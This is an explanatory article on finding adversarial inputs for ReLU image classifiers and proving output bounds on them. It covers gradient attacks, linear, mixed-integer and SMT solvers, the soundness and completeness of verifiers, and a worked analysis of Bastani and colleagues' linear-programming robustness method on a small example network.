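# Searching for adversarial inputs and proving output bounds in deep neural networks

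## Neural networks, adversarial inputs and the solvers used to study them

An adversarial input is a slightly changed input that makes a neural network give a wrong answer. In a common example, included in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a network correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a second picture that looks the same to a person. The change can also be physical. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which carefully placed black and white stickers led image classifiers to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs.

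Some methods search for adversarial inputs, while others prove that no input in a given region can push the network's output past a bound. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) treats the search as testing, which runs a system on chosen inputs and looks for failures, and the proof as verification, which must cover every input in the region. Output bounds also matter for networks that control machines, where an output beyond its limits could lock a robotic arm or push a car's throttle past its rated range. Search and proof methods both use the fact that the most common type of network computes a function made up of linear pieces.

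### ReLU networks and their linear regions

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers, from input to output, without loops. The layers before the output layer are the hidden layers. Each hidden unit takes the outputs a1, …, an of the previous layer, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds the products and a constant b, and replaces a negative result by zero:

z = w1·a1 + w2·a2 + … + wn·an + b, and h = max(0, z)

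The function max(0, z) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and a network whose hidden units all use it is a ReLU network. A unit is active when z is positive, and it then passes z on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and passes on zero. The output layer computes weighted sums without the max. In a classifier, it produces one score for each class. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines the label as the class with the highest score. Many classifiers then turn the scores into probabilities, but this preserves their order, so Huchette and colleagues leave it out when they analyse robustness. Training chooses the weights and constants, which are fixed by the time a search or proof is run on the network.

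The max is the only nonlinear operation in a ReLU network. For a given input, each active unit in the first layer outputs a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and each inactive unit outputs zero. The second layer forms weighted sums of those outputs, which are again weighted sums of the original inputs plus a constant, and the same holds for every later layer. The network therefore computes a single linear function ("linear" here allows a constant term) on all inputs that activate the same units. Such a set of inputs is a linear region. Each unit contributes one linear inequality to the description of the region, z > 0 if the unit is active and z ≤ 0 if it is inactive, so the region has flat sides. With two inputs, it is a polygon, possibly unbounded.

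Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, identify six commonly used definitions of "linear region" that do not agree. Some depend on which units are active, others only on the function the network computes. They also show that counting the regions exactly is intractable under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. Huchette and colleagues give an example of a network with one input and four units per layer in which each additional layer multiplies the number of regions by four, so ten layers, or forty units, produce more than a million regions.

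A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work out by hand. Call it the example network:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2), h2 = max(0, x1 − x2), m = h1 − 4·h2 − 0.4

The output m is the score of one class minus the score of another, so the network picks the first class when m is positive. With x1 on the horizontal axis and x2 on the vertical axis, the unit h1 switches on along the falling line x1 + x2 = 0, and h2 switches on along the rising line x1 = x2. The lines cross at the origin and divide the plane into four wedges, which are the linear regions.

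| Wedge | Inputs in it | Active units | Output m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | x1 + x2 > 0, x1 ≤ x2 | h1 | x1 + x2 − 0.4 |
| Right | x1 + x2 > 0, x1 > x2 | h1 and h2 | −3·x1 + 5·x2 − 0.4 |
| Bottom | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 > x2 | h2 | −4·x1 + 4·x2 − 0.4 |
| Left | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 ≤ x2 | none | −0.4 |

Neighbouring formulas give the same output on the border between their wedges. For example, the formulas for the top and right wedges both give 2·x1 − 0.4 along x1 = x2. The slope changes there, however, because increasing x1 raises the output in the top wedge but lowers it three times as fast in the right wedge.

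### Adversarial inputs, margin and pointwise robustness

A search or a proof starts from a seed, an input that the network classifies correctly. The radius r is the most that any one input coordinate may change. This measure of change is called the L-infinity distance. If the input has two coordinates, the points within radius r of the seed fill a square with sides of length 2r, because each coordinate can change independently.

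A margin is the score of the right class minus the score of a rival class, so a classifier with ten classes has nine margins at each seed. The label changes when any of them falls below zero. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, call a network robust at a seed, for a given radius, if every input within that radius receives the seed's label. The pointwise robustness is the distance from the seed to its nearest adversarial input, or more precisely the lower limit of the distances to adversarial inputs, since the two scores may only tie at exactly that distance.

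Suppose the example network has seed (0.4, 0.6) and the first class is correct. Then h1 = max(0, 1) = 1 and h2 = max(0, −0.2) = 0, so the margin is 1 − 0 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the network classifies the seed correctly. Raising x1 by 0.2 and lowering x2 by 0.2 gives the point (0.6, 0.4). The sum of the inputs is unchanged, so h1 is still 1, but h2 is now 0.2 and the margin is 1 − 0.8 − 0.4 = −0.2. The point (0.6, 0.4) is therefore an adversarial input at radius 0.2. The pointwise robustness is at most 0.2, though a nearer adversarial input may exist.

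Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered adversarial inputs by searching with an optimisation routine for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. The routine succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied, and other networks also mislabelled many of the altered images.

For an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.2 is fairly large. Bastani and colleagues disregarded any change above 20 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, which is about 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that smaller changes can be enough for images because images have so many coordinates. If every input to a weighted sum of n inputs moves by ε in the direction that raises its own term, and the weights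 have average size w, the sum rises by ε·w·n. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.5 and a change of 0.01 per pixel, the sum rises by 3.92. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linearity is enough to explain adversarial inputs, whereas earlier explanations had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. They noted in support that simple linear classifiers also have adversarial inputs.

### Gradient attacks

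Random changes are a poor way to find adversarial inputs. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, but the network still labelled about half of them correctly. It misclassified all of their adversarial images, whose distortions were roughly a sixteenth as large.

An attack is any procedure that searches for an adversarial input, and most attacks follow gradients. The gradient at a point lists how fast the output rises as each input increases; inside a linear region, these rates are the coefficients of the linear function. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss, a measure of the network's error on the right label, and moves every coordinate by the full radius ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, so the new input is x + ε·sign(gradient).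 On a linear model, no other change within the radius increases the loss more. At a radius of 0.25 on handwritten digits, the method produced error rates of 99.9% in a classifier without hidden layers and 89.4% in a deeper network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied a stronger version, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller signed steps, recomputes the gradient each time, and moves the input back within the radius whenever a step takes it outside. They restarted it from many random points within the radius, since different starts can end in different places. Restarts still help against newer architectures. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts per input raised the attack's success rate on every image dataset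 tested.

In the example network, whether the attack succeeds depends on where it starts. At the seed (0.4, 0.6) the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.4, so both entries of its gradient are 1, and lowering both inputs reduces the margin fastest. With radius 0.2, the one-step attack arrives at (0.2, 0.4), where the margin is still 0.2. Further steps don't move the point, because it is already in the corner of the square and the gradient has not changed. If the attack instead starts at (0.55, 0.5), in the right wedge, the gradient is (−3, 5), so the attack raises x1 and lowers x2 and ends at (0.6, 0.4), the adversarial input above. The right wedge covers one eighth of the square. Random starts inside it succeed and all others end at (0.2, 0.4), so ten random starts all fail about 26% of the time.

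Searching for adversarial inputs may be easier in larger networks. Mądry and colleagues ran gradient attacks from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered together, without outliers. They took this as evidence that gradient attacks rarely miss points with much higher loss, but conceded that isolated ones could exist.

### Linear programs, mixed-integer programs and SMT solvers

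A gradient attack uses the slope at one point at a time. A solver instead takes the whole problem as a list of conditions and either finds a point that meets them all or reports that none exists.

A linear program (LP) is the problem of maximising or minimising a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. An example is to maximise 3x + 2y subject to x + 2y ≤ 4, 3x + y ≤ 6, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. An LP solver returns the best point, x = 1.6 and y = 1.2, and its value, 7.2. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. If both x and y must be whole in this example, a MILP solver returns x = 2 and y = 0, with value 6. Rounding the LP's answer would not have found this point, because the nearest whole point, (2, 1), breaks the second inequality, and rounding down to (1, 1) gives only 5.

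LPs are easy in the sense that some algorithms solve every LP in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Leonid Khachiyan proved this in 1979, a result that the journal note *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Solving Linear Programs* called a "stunning theoretical breakthrough". It helps that the inequalities of an LP enclose a shape without dents or holes, so a point that no small move can improve is the best point overall. According to the course text *The Computational Complexity of LP and ILP*, the most popular method in practice is the older simplex algorithm, which can take exponential time, but only on contrived inputs.

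Whole-number conditions break the shape into separate pieces, and a point that is better than its neighbours may be far from the best. The same course text translates logic into arithmetic to prove that these conditions make the problem NP-hard. A true-or-false variable becomes a variable that must be 0 or 1, and the condition "p or not q" becomes p + (1 − q) ≥ 1. A fast method for every integer program would therefore quickly decide whether any such list of logical conditions can all be true at once, and would quickly solve a vast class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The best known algorithms for MILPs take exponential time in the worst case, but many practical instances are much easier.

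An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a formula that joins inequalities with "and", "or" and "not", and either returns values that make the formula true or reports that none exist. The article *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* works through the formula "not (a ≥ 3), and (a ≥ 3 or a ≥ 5)", where a is a number. The solver first treats the two inequalities as true-or-false statements and finds that the formula would hold if a ≥ 3 were false and a ≥ 5 were true. A second component, which handles arithmetic, rejects this combination and adds the rule "a ≥ 3 or not (a ≥ 5)". No combination satisfies both the formula and the new rule, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". If the formula contained a ≥ 1 instead of a ≥ 5, the solver could return a = 2.

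Describing a ReLU network with constraints requires an "or" for each hidden unit. Bastani and colleagues write that either z < 0 and h = 0, or z ≥ 0 and h = z, where z is the unit's value before the ReLU and h is its value after. An SMT solver can take this constraint directly, and a MILP can express it with one extra 0-or-1 variable per unit. An LP cannot express "or", so it can describe the network only after something else has determined which units are active.

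## What a failed search shows and what a proof shows

A property is a claim that every input in a stated region X gives an output in a stated set Y. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as the implication "if x is in X, then f(x) is in Y", where f is the function the network computes. For robustness, X contains every input within the radius of the seed, and Y contains every output that gives the right class the highest score. A proof has to establish the implication for every input in X. A search looks for a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output lies outside Y. A counterexample to robustness is called an adversarial input.

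The two goals correspond to opposite statements:

- Proof: for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.
- Search: for some x in X, f(x) is not in Y.

Either some input in the region violates the property or none does, so a method that could always determine whether a counterexample exists would also determine whether the property holds. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks, uses this fact. It specifies each property by describing its counterexamples, and a program proves the property by showing that no input fits the description (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). For a classifier with ten classes, the description joins nine conditions with "or", one for each rival class. A search succeeds if it finds an input in the region for which any rival wins, while a proof has to rule out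 all nine rivals across the whole region.

Many methods can settle only one of the two statements, because they replace a hard search space with an easier one. A restriction searches an easier subset. Any counterexample it finds is real, but it may miss counterexamples outside the subset, so it can disprove a property but not prove it. A relaxation searches an easier superset. It misses no counterexamples, so it can prove a property, but it cannot disprove one on its own because some of the counterexamples it finds may not correspond to any real input.

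### Testing, verification and the failure rate

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) distinguish testing, which looks for failures on chosen inputs, from verification, which they define as making a convincing case that a system will behave properly across a wide variety of conditions. They separately distinguish naturally occurring inputs from unusual ones. Measuring accuracy on a test set is testing on naturally occurring inputs. Statistical learning theory provides verification on such inputs by guaranteeing that the error rate is unlikely to exceed some threshold, but engineers rarely use these guarantees because they are so conservative. Measuring accuracy on adversarially altered images is testing on unusual inputs. They argue that security requires verification on unusual inputs, because an attacker can send inputs that the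 testers never tried.

Goodfellow and Papernot's main argument is that testing gives only a lower bound on the number of inputs that cause failure. An engineer who finds n such inputs knows that there are at least n, but needs to know that there are at most n to guarantee security. Goodfellow and Papernot compare this with the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

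The lower bound that a search gives can be very weak. Bastani and colleagues ran three searches on the same handwritten-digit network, allowing each pixel to change by up to 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. The fast gradient sign method found an adversarial input for one of the 10,000 test images. The optimisation routine of Szegedy and colleagues found them for 1.32% of the images, and a search based on linear programming found them for 7.15%. An engineer who ran only the first search might have thought the network almost perfectly robust. The true share could be higher than even 7.15%, since the third search also gives only a lower bound.

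Proofs set an upper limit on the failure rate, because each proof rules out failure for one seed. Suppose a search finds adversarial inputs for 7 of 100 seeds, and a verifier proves robustness for 90 of the others. The failure rate on these 100 seeds is then between 7% and 10%, because neither method settled the remaining 3.

In 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot wrote that "we should verify, but so far we only know how to test". Verification has since become a field with its own software, and the 2026 competition ranked thirteen programs.

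### A failed attack on the example network

At radius 0.2, the one-step attack on the example network fails from the seed, even though (0.6, 0.4) is an adversarial input. Restarting from random points helps, but ten restarts all miss about 26% of the time, and it takes 35 to bring that chance below 1%. Ten random guesses without gradients all miss about 92% of the time, because the adversarial inputs fill only 1/120 of the square.

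Calculating these chances requires knowing where the wedges lie, which nobody knows for a large network. After 100 failed restarts, an engineer could say with 95% confidence that the starting points from which this attack finds an adversarial input fill less than about 3% of the region. The region could still contain an adversarial input, and an attacker with a better method may find it.

An attack can also fail because something hides the gradient. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, imagine a classifier that outputs only its chosen label, without any scores. A tiny change to the input almost never changes the label, so the gradient gives the attack no direction to move in. If the example network output only its label, a gradient attack would stay wherever it started, but the network would still mislabel (0.6, 0.4). An attacker could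 instead train a second, smooth network to imitate the first and attack that one, because adversarial inputs for one network often fool the other. Goodfellow and Papernot also report that networks trained to resist one-step attacks, which need little computation, usually do resist them, but iterative attacks, which need more, usually still succeed. An attack may also fail because its implementation is weak or faulty.

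### Bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial input

The same argument applies to pointwise robustness, the distance from a seed to its nearest adversarial input. Finding an adversarial input at distance d shows that the pointwise robustness is at most d. Proving that none exists within radius r shows that it is at least r. Searches therefore tend to make a network look more robust than it is. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the distance their method estimates is never below the true one, so the method underestimates how many seeds have an adversarial input within a given radius.

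In the example network, the input (0.6, 0.4) gives an upper bound of 0.2 on the pointwise robustness, and a short proof gives a lower bound of 0.1. Within radius 0.1 of the seed, x1 lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and x2 lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The sum x1 + x2 is at least 0.8, so h1 is at least 0.8. The difference x1 − x2 is never positive, so h2 is 0. The margin h1 − 4·h2 − 0.4 is therefore at least 0.4 throughout the square, so the square contains no adversarial input.

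To narrow the interval, one can pick a radius inside it and try both the search and the proof again. A proof raises the lower bound to that radius, and an adversarial input lowers the upper bound to that radius or below. If neither method succeeds, the interval stays the same.

### Soundness, completeness and the three verdicts

A verifier can return three verdicts on a property: proved, broken or undecided. Liu and colleagues call them "holds", "violated" and "unknown". Programs built on solvers often use "UNSAT" for the first and "SAT" for the second, which can be confusing because "unsatisfiable" means the property is proved. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, states that SAT means a counterexample exists and UNSAT means none does.

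A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "undecided" would be sound. Completeness takes a lot of computation, and in practice it depends on the time limit, because a complete verifier that runs out of time leaves the property undecided.

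The proof above bounded h1 and h2 separately, then combined the lowest possible value of one with the highest possible value of the other. This is a relaxation, because it allows combinations of h1 and h2 that no input produces. The method is sound but incomplete, since at larger radii it can fail to prove a bound that is true.

| Radius | Lower bound on m from separate limits | Lowest m in the square | Verdict from the bound |
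|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Proved |
| 0.15 | −0.1 | 0.2 | Undecided |
| 0.20 | −0.6 | −0.2 | Undecided |

At radius 0.15, h1 can be as low as 0.7 and h2 as high as 0.1, which gives the bound 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.1 and leaves the property undecided. But h1 is lowest when x1 = 0.25 and h2 is highest when x1 = 0.55, so no single input gives both values. Each wedge can instead be bounded separately. In the part of the square inside the top wedge, the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.4, which is at least 0.3. In the part inside the right wedge, it is −3·x1 + 5·x2 − 0.4, which is at least 0.2. The property therefore holds, and the pointwise robustness is at least 0.15. At radius 0.2 the property is false, but bounding h1 and h2 separately again leaves it undecided. An undecided verdict is therefore not evidence of an adversarial input, just as a failed attack is not evidence of robustness.

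The competition penalizes wrong verdicts but not undecided ones. According to Ladner and colleagues, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided result, crash or timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only if the guess is more than 93.75% likely to be right.

Researchers use "sound" and "complete" inconsistently. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, describe their layer-by-layer analysis as sound, and as complete if the search steps are small enough that no class change within a step goes undetected. Liu and colleagues describe the same program as complete, and as sound under that condition. The two groups define the terms differently. Huang and colleagues call the search sound because they prove that any class change it finds is real, and complete when the steps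 are small enough that it misses none. Liu and colleagues count a missed class change as a failure of soundness, because a verifier that misses one declares a false property proved. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026), a paper on the verifier VeRAPAk, follows Huang and colleagues' usage in calling the verifier's attacks sound because the program runs every candidate point on the actual network before reporting it.

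Liu and colleagues also state that all the methods in their survey are sound, including the linear programming method of Bastani and colleagues. This is hard to accept under their own definition, because they note that the method considers only one linear segment of the network. In the example network at radius 0.2, the seed's linear region contains no adversarial input, since the margin in that part of the square never falls below 0.2. A program that searched only this region and returned "holds" would be wrong.

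### Checking a counterexample and checking a proof

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. The point (0.6, 0.4) is a valid counterexample if neither coordinate differs from the seed's by more than 0.2 and the margin is negative. The check is the same whether the point came from a gradient attack, a solver or a lucky guess, and the result holds even if the program that found the point has errors.

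A proof has no such short check, because it makes a claim about infinitely many inputs, and running the network on any number of them cannot confirm it. Someone who doubts the proof has to go through its steps or trust the program that produced it. There may be very many steps. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that deciding whether a property holds is NP-complete, and the simplest way of splitting the problem into cases can produce 2^n cases for n hidden units.

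The competition's rules reflect this difference. The organisers usually do not know in advance whether a property is true. When two programs disagree, the one that declared the property broken must supply a counterexample. If the organisers run the network on that counterexample and find it valid, the program that declared the property proved was wrong.

This procedure catches a false proof only if some other program finds the counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes SoundnessBench, a set of problems that addresses this gap. Each problem contains a planted counterexample, and some of these counterexamples are designed to be hard for standard attacks such as projected gradient descent to find. A verifier that returns "proved" on any of these problems probably has a bug, but passing the whole set does not prove that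 a verifier is sound.

### Whether adversarial search is testing or verification

Researchers disagree about how to classify two early methods, the linear programming method of Bastani and colleagues and the SMT-based method of Huang and colleagues. Dutta and colleagues write that the search for adversarial inputs "can be viewed as a testing approach", and name both methods as examples. They contrast both methods with their own goal, a range guaranteed to contain the output for every input in the region.

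Huang and colleagues call their method verification, which they reduce to a search for adversarial inputs. They argue that the search is exhaustive for the given region and kinds of change. If it finds a misclassification, the result is a falsification, and if it finds none in any layer, the result is a verification. Goodfellow and Papernot also classify the method as verification, but they say that it relies on assumptions, such as that only some of the hidden units matter for each input, and that an adversarial input that violates them could escape detection. They repeated the point in a later article, *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018).

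Researchers disagree less about the linear programming method. Huang et al. and Katz et al. both write that it verifies only an approximation of the property. Bastani et al. present it as a way to measure robustness and do not claim that it proves robustness. Liu et al. nevertheless include both methods in their survey of verification, which leaves out methods for generating test cases.

Whether a method is called verification or testing makes no difference when it finds an adversarial input, because running the network once on that input confirms the result. The label matters when the method finds nothing, because only a reader who takes the method for verification will conclude that the network is safe in that region. In a small example from Huang and colleagues, their program checked nine points in the input layer around one seed in the plane and reported no change of class, although the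 class does change inside the region. The program detected the change only when it continued the search in the first hidden layer.

The label also affects which comparisons seem natural. Huang and colleagues compared their program with two gradient-based attacks on how often each found an adversarial input and how close that input was to the original image. This is a good way to judge a testing tool, but it doesn't test whether a "safe" verdict is correct. Dutta and colleagues compared their program with another verifier on how many problems each solved within a time limit.

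The linear programming method is more accurately called testing, because it searches only one linear region and leaves the rest of the square unexamined. The SMT-based method has a better claim to be called verification, but only where its assumptions hold. Where nobody has checked them, it is safer to take a "safe" verdict to mean only that the search found no adversarial input.

### The choice of region

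Even a sound and complete verifier proves properties only for the input region it is given, and a search can only find counterexamples to properties stated for that region. Goodfellow and Papernot point out two limits that follow from this.

A proof covers the region around a particular seed, and nobody can list in advance all the inputs a network will receive. Proofs for every image in a test set do not cover a photograph taken tomorrow. Bastani and colleagues treat the test images as a random sample and use the share that have an adversarial input within the radius to estimate how often new images from the same source will have one. The estimate may no longer apply if the source changes, for example because someone replaces the camera.

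The shape of the region is a further problem, because the region stands in for "inputs a person would label the same". Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that the region contains only points so close to the original that a human observer would expect them to have the same class. No analysis of the network can confirm this assumption, since it concerns people's judgement.

A proof can cover too small a region. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot describe a defender who proves that no adversarial input exists within some radius, and an attacker who then finds a new kind of change that exceeds the radius but should leave the class unchanged. For example, shifting a black-and-white drawing sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same, but pixels along its edges change from 0 to 1, the largest change possible.

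A region can also be too large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the radius is 0.5, the region around every image contains the uniform grey image whose pixels are all 0.5. A classifier cannot label that image both "cat" and "dog", so it cannot be robust at this radius around both an image of a cat and an image of a dog. The resulting "adversarial input" would not be a mistake in any useful sense. Researchers mostly use small radii because people agree that everything within them looks alike, but Goodfellow and Papernot expect the region where the true class stays the same to be larger and less regular. Huang and colleagues let the user specify the changes to consider, such as scratches or a different camera angle. This allows more realistic regions, but the user has to decide what belongs in them.

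Some properties avoid both problems because they do not depend on a seed or on how an input looks to a person. Katz and colleagues studied networks from a prototype collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose inputs describe the speed and course of the aircraft and of any intruder nearby. They proved, for instance, that the system always reports "clear of conflict" if the intruder is sufficiently far away. The region follows from the physical situation, although an engineer still has to decide what distance is sufficient.

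## Linear programming within the starting point's linear region

In 2016, Bastani and colleagues published a method that uses a linear program to find the closest input in the seed's linear region that changes the label. Unlike a gradient attack, the calculation is exact, but it ignores every other region, so its usefulness depends on how often adversarial inputs lie in the same region as the seed.

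### From "or" constraints to a linear program

The method first describes the network exactly as a set of constraints, with every layer's outputs as variables. Each weighted sum gives an equality. Each ReLU, with input z and output h, gives an "or" between its inactive case (z < 0 and h = 0) and its active case (z ≥ 0 and h = z). The remaining inequalities require a chosen rival label to score at least as high as every other label. The pointwise robustness is the smallest distance from the seed at which these constraints have a solution for some rival label.

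A linear program cannot express an "or" between constraints, because the points that satisfy the "or" may not form a convex set. For example, (1, −3) and (−3, 1) both satisfy "x ≥ 0 or y ≥ 0", but their midpoint, (−1, −1), does not.

Bastani and colleagues remove each "or" by keeping only one of its two cases. This is a restriction, because any point that satisfies the case they keep also satisfies the original "or". To decide which case to keep, they run the network on the seed and note which units are active:

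- If the unit is active at the seed, keep z ≥ 0 and h = z.
- If the unit is inactive at the seed, keep z ≤ 0 and h = 0.

These two equalities are swapped in the original paper's section on the restriction, so that active units would output zero. Liu and colleagues give them correctly. Max-pooling layers, which output the largest value in each group of inputs, need a similar choice, and the restriction keeps whichever input was largest at the seed.

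The inequalities that remain describe the seed's linear region. The full linear program is then:

- Minimise d.
- No input coordinate differs from the seed's by more than d.
- Every weighted sum has its correct value.
- Every hidden unit satisfies the case that the seed satisfies.
- The rival label's score is at least as high as every other score.

The solver returns a distance d and an input at that distance. If no input in the region gives the rival label the highest score, the program has no solution.

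### The linear program on the example network

At the seed (0.4, 0.6), the example network's unit h1 is active and h2 is inactive. The restriction therefore limits the search to the top wedge, where x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0, so h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = 0. The only rival class wins or ties when h1 − 4·h2 − 0.4 ≤ 0, which in this wedge means x1 + x2 ≤ 0.4.

The inputs at the seed add up to 1. If each may change by at most d, the lowest possible sum is 1 − 2d, which reaches 0.4 when d = 0.3. The solver returns the point (0.1, 0.3), which lies in the top wedge and has a margin of zero, meaning the two scores tie. Any slightly lower sum changes the label.

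The nearest adversarial input is in the right wedge, where the margin is −3·x1 + 5·x2 − 0.4. Extending this formula back to the seed would give a margin of 1.4. Raising x1 and lowering x2 by d reduces that figure by 8d, so it reaches zero when d = 0.175, at the point (0.575, 0.425). This point lies in the right wedge, where the formula is correct. The pointwise robustness is therefore 0.175, and the linear program's estimate of 0.3 is about 70% too high.

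The difference comes from the slopes. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) constructs adversarial inputs within one linear piece of a ReLU network by taking a step whose length is the size of the output divided by the size of the gradient, plus a small amount to get past the tie. When the radius limits each coordinate separately, the size of the gradient is the sum of its entries' absolute values, which is 2 in the top wedge and 8 in the right wedge. The linear program searches only the top wedge, although the slope is much steeper just across the border.

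At radius 0.2 the method reports no adversarial input, even though (0.6, 0.4) is one. Liu and colleagues' published code for their version of the method returns "unknown" when the linear program has no solution, but "holds" when every coordinate of the solution differs from the starting point by at least the radius. On the example network at this radius, both coordinates change by 0.3, so the code would return "holds" for a false property.

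### Making the method fast enough to use

A large network has thousands of hidden units, and each one adds an inequality to the linear program. Most of these inequalities don't affect the answer. In a small example by Bastani and colleagues, six of the network's eight inequalities have no effect on the shape of the seed's region.

Their program therefore starts with only the equalities. It solves this smaller problem, checks the answer against the full list of constraints, adds those that the answer violates, and solves again. Leaving out constraints cannot move the answer farther from the seed, so an answer that meets the full list must be the closest point that does so. The process always ends because, at worst, the program adds every constraint.

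On the example network, the solver first returns the seed itself, at distance zero. The seed violates the condition that the rival wins. Adding that condition gives (0.1, 0.3), which satisfies all the others, so the solver never has to add the two inequalities that define the wedge. On Bastani and colleagues' handwritten-digit network, this procedure took about 1.5 seconds per image, compared with more than two minutes for solving the full linear program at once. At those rates, 10,000 test images would take about four hours instead of two weeks.

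They also save time by trying only one rival label, the one with the second-highest score at the seed, so a classifier with ten classes needs one linear program per seed instead of nine. But the runner-up is not always the easiest label to reach. Suppose one rival is 1 point behind the right class and gains 1 point on it per unit of change, while another is 2 points behind and gains 10. The runner-up needs a change of 1 to catch up, but the other rival needs only 0.2.

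The solver returns fractional pixel values, but the images store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so its answer must be rounded. That answer usually lies exactly where two labels' scores tie, so rounding can easily restore the right label. To guard against this when generating images for further training, Bastani and colleagues required the rival label's score to exceed every other score by at least 3.0.

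Suppose the example network's inputs can take only multiples of 0.04. Rounding (0.1, 0.3) up gives (0.12, 0.32), where the margin is 0.04 and the label is still right. If the rival's score must exceed the correct label's by 0.05, the solver returns (0.075, 0.275) instead. This rounds to (0.08, 0.28), where the margin is −0.04 and the label is wrong. The required gap also raises the distance from 0.3 to 0.325, so a distance measured with a gap overstates robustness a little more.

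### Adversarial frequency and severity

A distance for one seed describes the network at one point. To describe the whole network, Bastani and colleagues define two statistics, both of which depend on a threshold ε beyond which they ignore adversarial inputs. If ρ is the pointwise robustness at a randomly drawn seed, then:

- Adversarial frequency is the probability that ρ ≤ ε.
- Adversarial severity is the average of ρ among the seeds with ρ ≤ ε.

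A high frequency means that many seeds have an adversarial input within the threshold. For severity, however, a lower number is worse, because the adversarial inputs are closer to their seeds. Bastani and colleagues consider frequency more important and use severity mainly to separate networks with similar frequencies.

In practice they replace ρ with the linear program's distance and average over a test set. That distance is never smaller than ρ, because the linear program searches only some of the inputs and only one rival label. The estimated frequency on any given set of seeds can therefore be too low but never too high.

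The estimated severity can be wrong in either direction. Suppose three images have true distances of 4, 12 and 30, and the threshold is 20. The true frequency is two thirds and the true severity is 8. A search that returns 4, 25 and 30 misses the second image and gives a severity of 4, which makes the network look worse. A search that returns 10, 12 and 30 gives a severity of 11, which makes it look better. Severities from two searches are also hard to compare, because each search averages over only the images on which it succeeded.

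### The 2016 experiments

Bastani and colleagues first tested LeNet, a small network for recognising handwritten digits, on the MNIST dataset. They compared the linear program with the L-BFGS optimisation routine of Szegedy and colleagues, using a threshold of 20 on the pixel scale. Both took about the same time per image, but the linear program found adversarial inputs for more than five times as many test images.

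They then fine-tuned the network to try to make it more robust. They searched for an adversarial version of each training image, added the altered images to the training set with their correct labels, and continued training at a lower learning rate. They did this separately with each search method and evaluated every resulting network with both methods.

| Network | Test accuracy | Frequency by L-BFGS | Frequency by LP | Severity by L-BFGS | Severity by LP |
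|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LeNet | 99.08% | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| After two rounds with L-BFGS images | 99.15% | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
| After two rounds with LP images | 99.23% | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

Fine-tuning with L-BFGS images cut the frequency by a quarter when measured with L-BFGS, but by less than 3% when measured with the linear program. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the network had overfitted to L-BFGS, learning to resist the kind of image it produces while most of the network's other adversarial inputs remained. Earlier work had often measured robustness with the same attack used in training, which would have hidden this problem.

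Their own network did better than the original on both measures. But the fall from 7.15% to 5.03% is open to the same objection, because the linear program both generated the training images and measured the result. The independent evidence is the fall from 1.32% to 1.12% under L-BFGS, a difference of 20 of the 10,000 test images. A third attack would have been a fairer test. The case against measuring robustness with the training attack is stronger than the case that training on the linear program's images makes a network generally robust.

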